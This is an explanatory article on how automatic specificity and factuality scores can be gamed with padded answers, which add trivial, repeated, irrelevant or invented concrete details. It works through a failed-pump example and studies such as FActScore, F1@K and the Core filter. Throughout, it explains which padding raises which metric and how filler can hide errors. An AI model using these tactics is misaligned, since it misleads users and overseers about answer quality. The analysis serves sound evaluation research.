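# Gaming automatic specificity measures with concrete but uninformative detail

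## Why penalizing vague answers invites padded ones

A specificity measure is an automatic score meant to be high for precise answers and low for vague ones. Developers of language models want such scores because nobody can read every answer a model produces, and because vague answers do well on many other automatic checks, since a sentence that commits to nothing is hard to contradict or disprove. But a model can also raise its specificity score with padding, which is concrete detail that doesn't help answer the question. Padding may be trivial, repeated, irrelevant or invented, and training a model to score well can make padding common.

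### Checking answers that nobody can verify

Vagueness is most troublesome where people can't grade the answers. If a model forecasts events ten years off, or evaluates chess positions better than any grandmaster, no one can tell which of its individual judgments are right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing whether the answers are consistent with one another instead. A simple check asks the model a question, its negation and a paraphrase, then looks for contradictions among the replies. A model that gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening has made a mistake, whether or not the event happens.

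In general form, the tester picks a relation P between inputs and a relation Q that the correct answers must then satisfy. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots).$$

For the negation check, P holds when one question is the negation of the other, and Q holds when the two probabilities sum to one. A tester can run this check without knowing the right answer.

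The checks do find errors, even in a superhuman chess engine. Leela Chess Zero changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69% when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored the board in ways that don't affect the game. Among 2023 language models, GPT-4 violated the negation rule by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of question pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo did so on 52.6%.

A failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but the same researchers warn that passing one proves very little. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison task on which pretrained models far exceed people. The five annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set.

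### A failed pump

Suppose a pump has failed and an engineer asks a model why. The four possible causes are bearing wear, cavitation (vapour bubbles that form in the liquid and damage the metal as they collapse), a seal leak, and an electrical fault. The engineer can't open the pump yet to check the answer.

A vague answer might run:

> The failure probably reflects a combination of operating conditions and component ageing, and more than one factor may have contributed.

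An informative answer:

> Cavitation stopped the pump. Pressure at the inlet had dropped too low. The bearings, the seal and the motor are sound.

And a padded one:

> The failed unit is a CP-240 centrifugal pump, installed on 14 March 2019. Its seal is part 7741-B and its drive-end bearing is part 5520-K. Technicians serviced it on 2 February, and it stopped at 06:40 on 9 May.

The consistency check puts three questions to the model: Did cavitation cause the failure? Did something other than cavitation cause it? Did vapour bubbles stop the pump? A vague model replies that cavitation may have contributed and that other things may have contributed, and both replies can be true at once. An informative model is more likely to be caught, since it contradicts itself if it blames cavitation under one wording and the motor under another. A padded model gives the same part numbers and dates each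 time, assuming it copied them from a maintenance log. If it invented them, they might change between replies, and the check could detect that. An engineer who began with four candidate causes still has four after reading either the vague answer or the padded one.

It is well documented that vague answers can pass quality checks. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question will satisfy their negation and paraphrase checks. For chatbots, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, built a trivial bot that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Crowd workers judged 70% of its replies sensible in context, a label that also covers consistency with earlier parts of the conversation. The figure for DialoGPT, a neural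 chatbot of the time, was 62%.

Their remedy was to also ask the workers whether each sensible reply was specific to the conversation. None of the trivial bot's replies were, against 39% of DialoGPT's, and averaging the two scores put the chatbots in the right order, with DialoGPT at 51% and the trivial bot at 35%. So a specificity score can work when people apply it to systems that nobody has tuned to it. Even then, a useless reply can count as specific. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in their paper on Google's dialogue model LaMDA, give the example of a user who asks how to throw a ball and is told to pick it up and then throw it. The reply is sensible and specific to the question but useless, and the LaMDA team added an "interestingness" score to distinguish such replies from better ones.

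### From measuring to training

Scoring gets harder once the score becomes a training target. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a scorer grades them, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. The update depends only on the grades, so if an empty answer and a good one get the same grade, training doesn't favor the good one. *MetaRubric* (2026) points out that under GRPO, a common algorithm that grades each answer relative to the others in its group, a response credited with a required action it omitted can match or beat one that performed the action.

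Reward hacking means raising the score used in training without improving, or while harming, what the score should measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates this with a toy task. Each prompt gives six digits and a table for replacing each digit with a pair of digits, so the correct answer is twelve digits long. The scorer checks only the last pair, so an answer with the right last pair and garbage before it gets the same score as a correct answer.

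Training on real text can teach a model to be vague. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions and rewarded it, in part, when a checker found its claims supported by retrieved evidence. With a strong checker, the answers shrank. Asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model answered, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker extracted one claim and found it supported. Across the test sets, 86.1% of this model's claims were supported, against 54.0% for a model trained with a weaker checker, yet its answers were slightly less similar to those physicians had written (0.591 against 0.600 on a similarity score). Countermeasures closed off each shortcut and exposed another. Very short answers gave way to answers that skipped the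 search for evidence, and then to answers in languages other than English, which the checker's English-only prompt couldn't handle. None of those later shortcuts was padding, but penalizing vague answers can be expected to expose new shortcuts in the same way.

The obvious patch for hedging is to charge for it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image captioners, does so by multiplying the reward by

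$$\exp(-c \cdot \max(0,\, n_{\mathrm{amb}} - n_{\mathrm{free}})),$$

where n_amb counts the uncertain phrases in a caption and n_free is an allowance that grows with the caption's length. With c at 0.1, one hedge too many costs about 10% of the reward and five cost about 39%. In that system the penalty sits on top of a reward that compares the caption's claims, so it doesn't have to carry the whole load. Taken alone, though, a penalty on hedges would let the padded pump answer through untouched. It contains no hedges at all.

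There is also reason to expect padding to be the easier way to comply, at least when a consistency check is running too. Suppose a specificity measure gives one point per concrete statement, and the check subtracts c points for each contradiction. If naming a cause leads to a contradiction with probability q, naming it earns 1 − qc points on average, while a date from the maintenance log earns the full point. Naming the cause still adds to the score if qc is below 1, so this reward needn't drive out the real answer. But whenever there is any risk of contradiction, the date earns more points, and a maintenance log contains many dates. This calculation uses a made-up reward and can't substitute for a training run.

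The closest thing to a proof comes from work on reading a model's internal activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe, a small classifier that takes those activations as input, to say whether a statement is true, without any labels. For each yes-no question they formed one statement answering "yes" and another answering "no", with probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and they minimized the sum of two terms:

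$$[p^+ - (1 - p^-)]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The left-hand term is a negation check. The vaguest possible probe, one that outputs 0.5 for everything, satisfies it, so the loss includes the other term to force confidence. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, then proved that any yes-no property of the questions can bring the loss to its optimum. If h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, chosen on any basis, then setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero.

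They also demonstrated this by appending a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to each of a set of film reviews. The probes should have detected whether a review was positive, but their accuracy on that fell to 50%, which is chance. In a substantial number of runs, the probe instead perfectly separated the reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". The penalty on 0.5 had ruled out the noncommittal solution but left every committed one equally good. The padded pump answer is similar in that it gives definite details about something nobody asked about, though the analogy is limited because a probe doesn't write free text.

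### How true filler raises a factuality score

A fact check might help with this. The standard automatic method is decompose-then-verify, and its best-known version is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). A language model splits a long answer into subclaims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and a checker compares each subclaim with a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The score is the answer's factual precision, the share of its subclaims that the checker finds supported. On biographies checked by human annotators, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

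Splitting the answer into subclaims improved on grading it whole, since most long answers mix true and false statements. But two features of the score, both stated by Min and colleagues, leave it open to padding. Every subclaim has equal weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, also lists. And the score measures only precision, so omissions don't affect it.

Take an answer about the pump with ten subclaims, of which the checker supports six. Its factual precision is 60%. Add ten truisms (a pump moves fluid, the pump was running before it stopped, and so on) and the checker supports 16 of 20, or 80%. The four errors are all still there. In general, if s of n subclaims have support and the model adds k true ones, the score changes by

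$$\frac{s+k}{n+k} - \frac{s}{n} = \frac{k(n-s)}{n(n+k)},$$

which is positive whenever s is less than n. Any answer short of 100% gains from true filler, and the worse the answer, the more it gains from the same amount. Thirty truisms would take the example to 90% and seventy to 95%.

Deleting the four false subclaims would raise the score even more, to 6 out of 6, but a model has to know which four are false to do that. It can add truisms without knowing. Requiring a minimum detail level, meaning the number of supported subclaims in the answer, to guard against short, safe replies doesn't help either, because the filler raises that number from 6 to 16.

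The human version of FActScore partly guarded against padding by letting annotators mark a subclaim as irrelevant to the prompt. The published percentages imply that these subclaims counted against the model. PerplexityAI often copied search results wholesale, and 14.8% of its output, counting abstentions in the total, was marked irrelevant. But this label would not catch an on-topic truism, and the automatic version, as its designers describe it, checks only whether each subclaim is supported. *Core* (2024) reports that popular metrics of this kind often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text.

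### The missing experiment

Training a model with rewards for both passing consistency checks and being specific, then counting what the added detail contains, would settle the matter. A modest search of preprints found no such experiment, though one may exist. The closest work found is LaMDA, for which Thoppilan and colleagues collected sensibleness and specificity labels on 6,400 dialogues and trained a discriminator on them to re-rank candidate replies. Sensibleness included not contradicting earlier turns, but people supplied the labels, and the system did not check its answers by negating or rewording the question.

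Researchers have optimized for consistency without a specificity reward, and the results don't suggest that this makes answers more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts until they agreed better with one another. The forecasts improved on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. Among unadjusted forecasters, though, some checks tracked accuracy closely. The correlation for a check on conditional probabilities reached 0.92 on one set of questions, while the negation check was erratic, at 0.60 on that set and −0.36 on another. *Co-rewarding* (2025) is more encouraging about agreement across analogous questions as a training signal, but it studies reasoning tasks, which leave little room for vague prose. *CLARity* (2025) tried a consistency reward based on fixed text patterns and got shorter responses fitted to the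 patterns, with answer accuracy down 11.4%. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that none of the label-free techniques they tested did reliably well on datasets built to be less convenient, including ones with questions that have no well-defined answer.

The evidence on padding therefore comes from related work on factuality training that rewards supported subclaims, checklist rewards that a judge assigns for required items, and the preferences of LLM judges. Even in these settings, rewarding detail doesn't reliably produce fuller answers. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that strict grounding rewards and generic rewards for detail and relevance improved support but encouraged conservative answers that left out requested content. This work addresses specificity without a consistency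 check, so the effect of adding one can only be inferred.

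## What makes a detail informative, and what automatic measures count instead

The service date in the padded pump answer is exact, true and possibly new to the engineer, but it doesn't help explain the failure. Four properties of a claim are easy to confuse: how specific it is, how much the reader learns from it, how much of that is about the question, and whether it is true. Most automatic measures track only one or two of these, so padding can score well without having the others.

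### Four properties of a claim

The more a claim rules out, the more specific it is. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) expressed this idea in numbers in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. They imagined a census of three people, a, b and c, that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person has four possible descriptions, so the census has 64 possible results. The sentence "a is female" rules out 32 of them, while "a is male and young, and b is female and young" rules out 60.

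The amount of information in a sentence i is then the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$\mathrm{inf}(i) = -\log_2 P(i).$$

If all 64 results are equally likely, "a is female" has a probability of one half and carries 1 bit, since each bit halves the number of possibilities. The longer sentence has a probability of 4/64 and carries 4 bits.

Two statements can be compared without probabilities if one entails the other, meaning that its truth guarantees the other's. The statement that entails the other carries all of its information and perhaps more, so "Technicians serviced the pump on 2 February" is more specific than "Technicians serviced the pump in February". But entailment can't rank the 2 February statement against "Cavitation stopped the pump", because neither guarantees the other. An automatic measure needs probabilities, or some stand-in for them, to compare such claims.

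Informativeness is the same quantity with the reader's background knowledge e taken into account:

$$\mathrm{inf}(h/e) = -\log_2 P(h \mid e).$$

If the background already entails a claim, the claim has a probability of 1 and zero informativeness, however specific it is. *Core* weights each subclaim by an estimate of its informativeness. The background it uses is a list of bleached claims, which are statements true of almost anything in the domain, such as "this person exists".

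Information about the question needs one more ingredient, a list of possible answers. Call the list H, and let exactly one answer on it be right. The reader's uncertainty is

$$U(H \mid e) = -\sum_{h \in H} P(h \mid e)\,\log_2 P(h \mid e),$$

and a claim k provides as much information about the question as it removes uncertainty:

$$U(H \mid e) - U(H \mid e, k).$$

Carnap and Bar-Hillel called this drop in uncertainty the "amount of specification". In their example, a man named Jones is bright with probability 1/4, average with probability 1/2 and dull with probability 1/4, which makes 1.5 bits of uncertainty. He takes an intelligence test. A score above 80% rules out "dull" and leaves "bright" and "average" equally likely, which reduces the uncertainty by half a bit, to 1 bit. A score between 60% and 80% leaves all three probabilities unchanged. That result had an even chance of occurring,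 so it carries 1 bit of informativeness, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how bright Jones is.

None of these quantities depends on whether a sentence is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel say that a false sentence with a lot of content is highly informative in their sense. A self-contradiction has probability zero, so its information is infinite, and they call it "too informative to be true". Anyone who uses the formulas to score answers has to check separately whether the answers are true.

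### The pump example in bits

The engineer starts with four equally likely causes, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The answer may contain any of the statements below. The probabilities are made up for the example.

| Statement | Probability if cavitation is the cause | Probability under each other cause | Informativeness | Information about the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pump moves fluid | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
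| The drive-end bearing is part 5520-K | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0 bits |
| Operators heard a rattle like gravel | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 bits | 0.79 bits |
| Cavitation stopped the pump | 1 | 0 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The rattle's overall probability is the average of its probabilities under the four causes, (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3, and −log₂ 0.3 is about 1.7 bits. Bayes' rule then gives cavitation a new probability of (0.25 × 0.9)/0.3 = 0.75 and each other cause about 0.083. The uncertainty of that distribution is 1.21 bits, down from 2 bits before the rattle was known, so the rattle removes 2 − 1.21 = 0.79 bits.

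Applying Bayes' rule to the bearing's part number leaves the probabilities of the four causes unchanged, because the number has a probability of 0.01 whichever cause is right. Yet the part number scores more than three times as high as the correct diagnosis on informativeness alone.

The formulas have two general consequences, at least when the answers start out equally likely. First, a claim never gives the reader more information about the question than it gives in total, so a filter that deletes claims with zero informativeness deletes nothing that would have helped, assuming it correctly models what the reader already knows. Second, an answer can provide at most 2 bits of information about the question, but any amount of information about side facts. Once an answer has named the cause, adding side facts can therefore keep raising a score that sums informativeness, without limit.

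The drop in uncertainty can be negative when the answers don't start out equally likely. An engineer might be 97% sure of cavitation and give each of the other three causes 1%. A pressure record showing a normal inlet then leaves all four causes equally likely. Uncertainty has risen from 0.24 bits to 2, so the record scores −1.76 bits, although it saved the engineer from a probable mistake. Carnap and Bar-Hillel noted that single values can be negative and proved that the average over possible findings never is. A common alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities moved instead of how much they narrowed. It gives the pressure record about 3 bits, and it equals the drop in uncertainty whenever the answers start out equally likely, as they do in the rest of these examples.

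### Four kinds of padding

Each kind of padding lacks one of these properties.

Trivial padding adds nothing to what the reader already knew. "A pump moves fluid" is an obvious example, but trivial padding can also look concrete. If the engineer mentioned in the question that the pump stopped at 06:40 on 9 May, repeating the time and date in the answer adds exact detail but no new information.

Padding that repeats an earlier claim adds no information, though the claim may have been the most useful one available when it first appeared. A scorer must therefore add each claim to the background before scoring the next. Otherwise, five paraphrases of "cavitation stopped the pump" will get 10 bits on a question whose answer carries only 2.

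Irrelevant padding may be surprising and true, but it is equally likely under every possible answer, like the bearing number.

Invented padding lacks truth but can otherwise seem informative. If a model makes up the gravel-like rattle, an engineer who believes it becomes 0.79 bits less uncertain about the cause. If the real cause was a seal leak, the engineer's probability for the seal has dropped from 25% to about 8%. A made-up detail can also be true by luck. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, covers both cases with the rule that speakers shouldn't say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for.

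That rule is one of several maxims that Grice thought people normally follow, and expect others to follow, when they talk for a shared purpose. Under the maxims of quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant." He illustrated both kinds with examples of helping someone at work. A mechanic who needs four screws doesn't want two or six, and a cook mixing ingredients doesn't want to be handed a good book.

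Grice doubted whether his list needed a rule against saying too much, partly because the rule requiring relevance might already cover it. The calculation in bits lends this some support, since the bearing number's 6.6 bits are a problem only because none of them concern the failure. Grice also explained that surplus information can do harm because hearers tend to assume the speaker had a reason for including it. An engineer who reads the seal's part number may start to suspect the seal. Padding can therefore leave the reader worse off than leaving the detail out would, even if every word is true.

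The kinds of uninformative detail overlap. For example, a serial number can be both invented and irrelevant, so a measure that detects only one of those faults may still catch it.

### Harder cases

Details that lend credibility are harder to classify, because they can be informative in ordinary use and become padding once training rewards them. Suppose the answer adds that its diagnosis comes from that morning's pressure log. This doesn't point to any particular cause, but it may give the engineer reason to trust the diagnosis. Say that an unsupported diagnosis of cavitation has a 70% chance of being right, with the remaining 30% split evenly among the other causes. That diagnosis provides 0.64 bits. If diagnoses that cite a log are right 90% of the time, this one provides 1.37 bits, so mentioning the log adds 0.73. The gain disappears if answers that cite logs are no longer right more often.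 A model that has learned to cite a log every time will be right 70% of the time with or without the citation, and an engineer who still believes 90% will be overconfident.

Needlessly exact numbers mix useful and useless information in one claim. If cavitation in this pump begins below 0.6 bar, "inlet pressure was about 0.4 bar" is enough. "Inlet pressure was 0.4127 bar" adds roughly 10 bits of specificity, assuming every reading that rounds to 0.4 was equally likely, but no further information about the cause. A filter that keeps or drops whole claims can't remove only the surplus digits. A blanket rule against decimals wouldn't work either, because if cavitation begins below 0.41 bar, the extra digits are needed to tell whether the pressure was low enough to cause it.

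What counts as context depends on the reader. An experienced engineer learns nothing from being told that low pressure lets a liquid form vapour bubbles, but an apprentice may need that explanation to understand the pressure reading. Carnap and Bar-Hillel set this problem aside by imagining an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics and instantly draws every consequence of every fact. For that reader, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information. Real readers miss consequences, so a sentence that spells one out can be the most useful in the answer even if it carries no information under the theory. The question matters as much as the reader. Grice acknowledged that a cook who doesn't want an oven cloth while mixing might welcome one later. Similarly, the engineer needs the bearing's part number when ordering a bearing.

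Facts can also be useful only in combination. An engineer who has never seen the code table learns nothing about the cause from "The controller logged code E7", and an engineer who doesn't know which code was logged learns nothing about it from "Code E7 means vapour at the inlet". Together, the two sentences point to cavitation. Carnap and Bar-Hillel give a numerical case in which two sentences carry 1 bit each and their conjunction carries 6. Splitting an answer into subclaims and judging each one alone can therefore discard both halves of a good argument.

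Whether a detail is padding therefore depends on the question, the reader and the rest of the answer. Most of the measures that developers have used score the text alone.

### Rare words

Word rarity is among the oldest stand-ins for specificity. The inverse document frequency of a word w is

$$\mathrm{IDF}(w) = \log \frac{R}{c_w},$$

where R is the number of texts in a collection and c_w is the number of those texts that contain the word. It has the same form as the informativeness formula, since c_w/R is the probability that a randomly chosen text contains w. The word takes the place of the claim, and the collection takes the place of the reader's background. The question doesn't come into it.

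Suppose a company has 100,000 maintenance reports, of which 2,000 mention cavitation and 10 mention part 7741-B. With logarithms to base 2, "cavitation" scores 5.6 and "7741-B" scores 13.3. A model rewarded for rare words could therefore score highly by listing part numbers.

See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, showed what happens when rarity goes too far. Their chatbot was a small recurrent network, a design that predates current language models, and it tended toward dull replies such as "I like all kinds of music." They rescaled IDF to run from 0 to 1, called the result NIDF, and added it to the score by which the program chose each next word:

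$$\log P(w \mid \text{conversation so far}) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{NIDF}(w).$$

A larger λ favors rarer words. In one example, the user says they are studying law. At λ = 0 the bot replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!", and at 3 it also asked how long the user had been studying. At 7 it produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". At 10 the reply was a meaningless string of words from several languages. The average rarity of the words kept rising, from 17.1% at λ = 0 to 38.5% at 7 and 71.9% at 10. Replies stopped making sense at different values of λ in different conversations, so no single cutoff would have caught the problem every time.

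See and colleagues then had over 100 crowdworkers chat with each of 28 versions of the bot. The extreme settings scored poorly on engagingness, and the best score came at a λ of 4, which made the bot about as specific as human-written conversation. Workers also found this version more interesting, but less fluent and less sensible, than a comparison bot adjusted only to reduce repetition.

In a follow-up, workers saw two conversations and chose the more interesting bot. They preferred the λ = 4 version to the comparison bot 75.5% of the time, and the λ = 6 version 84.1% of the time. For both, the most common reason was "More information". These were small-talk bots with assigned personalities such as "I'm left handed", so they had no question to answer and little to be informative about. The workers may have meant only that the bot said more about itself. Still, λ = 6 did better in this comparison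 than λ = 4, even though it was past the setting people found most engaging.

See and colleagues also tried training the bot on examples labelled by their average rarity, then asking it for a given level. Across the settings they illustrate, rarity ranged only from 16.8% to 24.4%, and every reply was appropriate. The bot had learned to imitate replies of a given rarity instead of maximizing rarity. A reward that increases with each additional rare word does not limit rarity in this way.

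### Names and numbers

An even simpler measure counts names, dates, quantities and identifiers, and sometimes divides the count by the length of the text. I found no study dedicated to this measure, but the pump answers show its weakness. The informative answer contains no such items, while the padded answer contains seven: a model number, two part numbers, three dates and a time of day.

The easiest way to raise a specificity count is to copy details from a log or, where nobody checks, to make numbers up. Counting only distinct items would stop a model from getting credit twice for the same date, but the model could still get credit by adding a new one.

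### Trained sentence classifiers

Researchers have also trained programs on sentences that people labelled as general or specific. The best known is SpeciTeller (Li and Nenkova, 2015), which scores a sentence from 0 (general) to 1 (specific), based partly on shallow features such as length and word rarity.

D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias (2026), in *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation*, tested the specificity measure on Wikipedia and three sets of software documentation. On Wikipedia, its scores rose closely with sentence length (rank correlation 0.754). On the software texts, the correlation was weaker, between 0.242 and 0.417. The team also edited sentences by hand to see whether the score would move in the right direction, and it usually did. But one edit meant to make a sentence more specific added a duplicated "such as" clause and a stray duration, "02d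 23h 58m 59s", and the score rose from 0.277 to 0.595.

Another classifier, adapted to each set of texts, often disagreed with SpeciTeller about which sentences were specific, with rank correlations ranging from −0.066 to 0.510. *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2018) had already observed that classifiers trained on news or classroom discussion fall short on other kinds of text. In *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion* (2019), the best cutoffs for sorting students' remarks with SpeciTeller were 0.02 and 0.78, so a remark scoring 0.03 counted as medium.

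These programs have some use. D'Antonio and colleagues had a language model write three revisions of each of 60 technical sentences. The revision chosen by SpeciTeller's score changed specificity as requested 83.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the first revision. With another model's revisions, the gain was 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. The models wrote the revisions without access to the scores, so the test doesn't show what a model would write if SpeciTeller were its reward, though longer sentences are a reasonable guess.

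### Counting supported claims

Unlike the measures discussed so far, F1@K accounts for whether details are true. It comes from SAFE, a fact-checking method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, and combines factual precision with a requirement that the response contain enough information.

If an answer has T subclaims and a checker finds S of them supported, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K},$$

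and the score is zero when S is zero. P is factual precision. R_K stands in for recall, the share of the desirable facts that the answer includes. Nobody can list every fact that a good long answer should contain, so K is just a target number. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes it as the number of supported claims up to which a user cares about recall. *VERISCORE* (2024), a later checker that adopted the metric, sets K to the median number of claims that the compared models produce for that type of prompt. If most of those models pad, K goes up, and a short, complete answer loses points.

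According to *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an answer gets a high F1@K "only by being both highly factual and sufficiently detailed". A list of truisms meets both conditions. Adding ten truisms to the earlier ten-subclaim pump answer raises its precision from 0.6 to 0.8. With K at 20, recall rises from 0.3 to 0.8, so F1@K doubles from 0.40 to 0.80.

Ten paraphrases of one supported sentence would have the same effect as the truisms. The formula doesn't compare claims with each other, so S measures how much information an answer contains only if we assume that answers don't repeat facts. That may be a fair assumption about models that haven't been trained on the score. *Precise Information Control* avoids it by counting unique claims from a list supplied with the prompt, so repeated facts and facts that aren't on the list don't increase recall. But this method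 requires someone to supply the list, and the engineer who doesn't know why the pump failed can't write one.

F1@K can even encourage guessing. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T + K}.$$

Suppose a model considers adding one more claim, which the checker will find supported with probability q. The expected score becomes 2(S + q)/(T + K + 1), which is an increase whenever q is greater than S/(T + K), or half the current score. An answer scoring 0.40 gains on average from any extra claim with more than a 20% chance of passing. Under precision alone, the claim would need more than a 60% chance. The recall term was meant to stop models from saying too little, but it also makes it easier to raise the score by making things up.

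Irrelevant facts also earn credit if they are true. SAFE includes a relevance check meant to exclude them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that VERISCORE's designers objected to this check because it also discarded many claims worth verifying. The paper still lists SAFE, along with FActScore and VERISCORE, among the metrics that credit supported claims regardless of relevance. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. However, an overly strict filter can remove evidence along with irrelevant detail.

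F1@K ranks the original pump answers in the wrong order. The informative answer makes five claims (the cause, the low pressure and three sound components), so it scores 0.40 when K is 20 and every claim is supported. The padded answer makes about seven claims and scores 0.52. A smaller K would raise both scores, but the padded answer stays ahead as long as K is at least 6.

### Asking a language model

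The remaining option is to describe specificity in words and have an LLM judge rate the text. With no formula, the rating depends heavily on what the instructions specify and what the judge is shown.

D'Antonio and colleagues had three human annotators and four language models rate 80 sentences on the same five-point scale, from very vague to very specific. The instructions defined specificity by concrete details, identifiable entities and explicit operational information. The raters saw each sentence on its own, without a question, so they could not have marked it down for failing to answer one. The bearing number would deserve a high rating under those conditions.

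The human annotators didn't agree closely with one another either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, pairs of annotators scored between roughly 0.20 and 0.30 on one set of sentences and between 0.07 and 0.49 on the other. The largest judge, with 120 billion parameters, matched the human ratings no more consistently than judges with 12 to 20 billion. The small sample and the annotators' lack of technical expertise may explain some of the low agreement, but it also suggests that people don't share a firm notion of how specific a sentence is when they aren't considering its purpose.

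A judge given the question and the whole answer could detect irrelevance and repetition. It would still need a source to check invented details against, and it could reward those details if it were biased toward concrete wording. When a judge rates each sentence separately, the easiest way to game it is to put an exact-looking detail in every sentence.

The table compares the measures across the kinds of padding. The SpeciTeller entry on repetition is based on the single edit described above, and the other entries follow from how each measure works.

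| Measure | Cheapest way to raise it | Trivial padding | Repeated padding | Irrelevant padding | Invented padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average word rarity | Use rarer words, with or without sense | Usually lowers the score | Raises it if the repeated words are rare | Raises it if the words are rare | Raises it if the words are rare |
| Count of names and numbers | Copy out dates and identifiers | Raises it if the truism includes a name or number | Raises it, unless the counter merges duplicates | Raises it | Raises it |
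| SpeciTeller | Lengthen the sentence | Can raise it | Raised it in one edit, along with a stray duration | Can raise it | Can raise it |
| F1@K without a relevance filter | Add claims that are easy to support | Raises it | Raises it, unless the checker merges duplicates | Raises it | Raises it on average if enough guesses pass the checker |
| LLM rating of single sentences | Add an exact-looking detail to each sentence | Probably low, unless the truism looks concrete | The judge can't see repeats in other sentences | Raises it | Raises it |

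## Trivial and repeated claims, and how the Core filter removes them

Truisms and repetitions are the easiest padding to write, because a model can produce them with almost no information about its subject. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues measured how much they inflate factual precision and built a filter, Core, that deletes trivial and repeated subclaims before the checker runs. Their paper, also called *Core*, came out in 2024 and again, with further experiments, in 2025. The filter defeats both of the attacks they tried, but in its basic form it would let through every date and part number in the padded pump answer.

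### Training models to write filler

A prompt is enough to produce the effect. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a biography of the footballer Adil Rami, 81.5% of the answer's subclaims were supported. They then asked for something obviously true about him, repeated in different words, and the answer scored 100%. It called him a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league.

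Few users ask for truisms, so the team also trained models to write them when asked for an ordinary biography. They wrote a few samples by hand and had Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write many more in the same style. They fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, on the results. One version of each model learned to write truisms such as "Song Kang has a name" and "Song Kang has done something". The other learned to repeat a safe fact and to list alternatives where the facts were uncertain. One example given to Mistral says in twenty different ways that Song Kang has a degree from Konkuk University.

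On biographies, Mistral's normal answers had a FActScore of 54.0%, while its truisms scored 83.0% and its repetitive texts 78.0%. GPT-2's truisms scored nearly as high, at 82.2%, but its repetitive texts scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that repetition can help only if the model knows at least one fact about the person.

The gains were smaller where normal answers already scored well. On medical questions, truisms raised Mistral's score only from 83.4% to 83.6%, though repetition raised it to 87.3%. VERISCORE, which extracts only verifiable claims, was already robust to truisms. On geographic topics, truisms scored 67.4% under VERISCORE, compared with 78.7% for normal text and 78.9% for repetition.

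These models wrote filler because they were trained on filler. The experiment therefore shows that filler raises the score, but not that a model rewarded with FActScore would learn to write filler on its own.

The team also tested whether filler could hide errors. They extracted the supported subclaims from normal biographies, had one language model falsify some of them, and had another merge the subclaims into a readable summary. This lowered the average FActScore from 54.0% to 47.7%. They then added sentences from the filler models. The corrupted biographies scored 54.2% with six truisms, slightly above the normal biographies, and 57.0% with ten. Repetitive sentences worked almost as well, raising the score above that of the normal biographies at eight sentences and to 56.2% at ten.

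Texts about culture and entertainment needed more filler, partly because true filler adds less to a score that is already high. Their score fell from 81.5% to 72.4% after corruption, and it took about fifty truisms to raise it to 82.2%. The fall is puzzlingly small, because Jiang and colleagues describe falsifying supported subclaims with a probability of 0.5, which should have cut precision to 50% or less. Either the procedure changed fewer claims than that description suggests, or the checker missed many of the planted errors.

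### How Core selects claims

Core fits between the step that splits an answer into subclaims and the step that checks them:

1. A language model splits each sentence into subclaims, as usual.
2. An inference model, which judges whether one text entails another, tests whether each subclaim follows from the sentence it came from.
3. Each subclaim gets a weight, which can reflect how informative it is.
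4. The inference model tests every pair of subclaims for entailment in both directions. For 43 subclaims, that means 1,806 tests.
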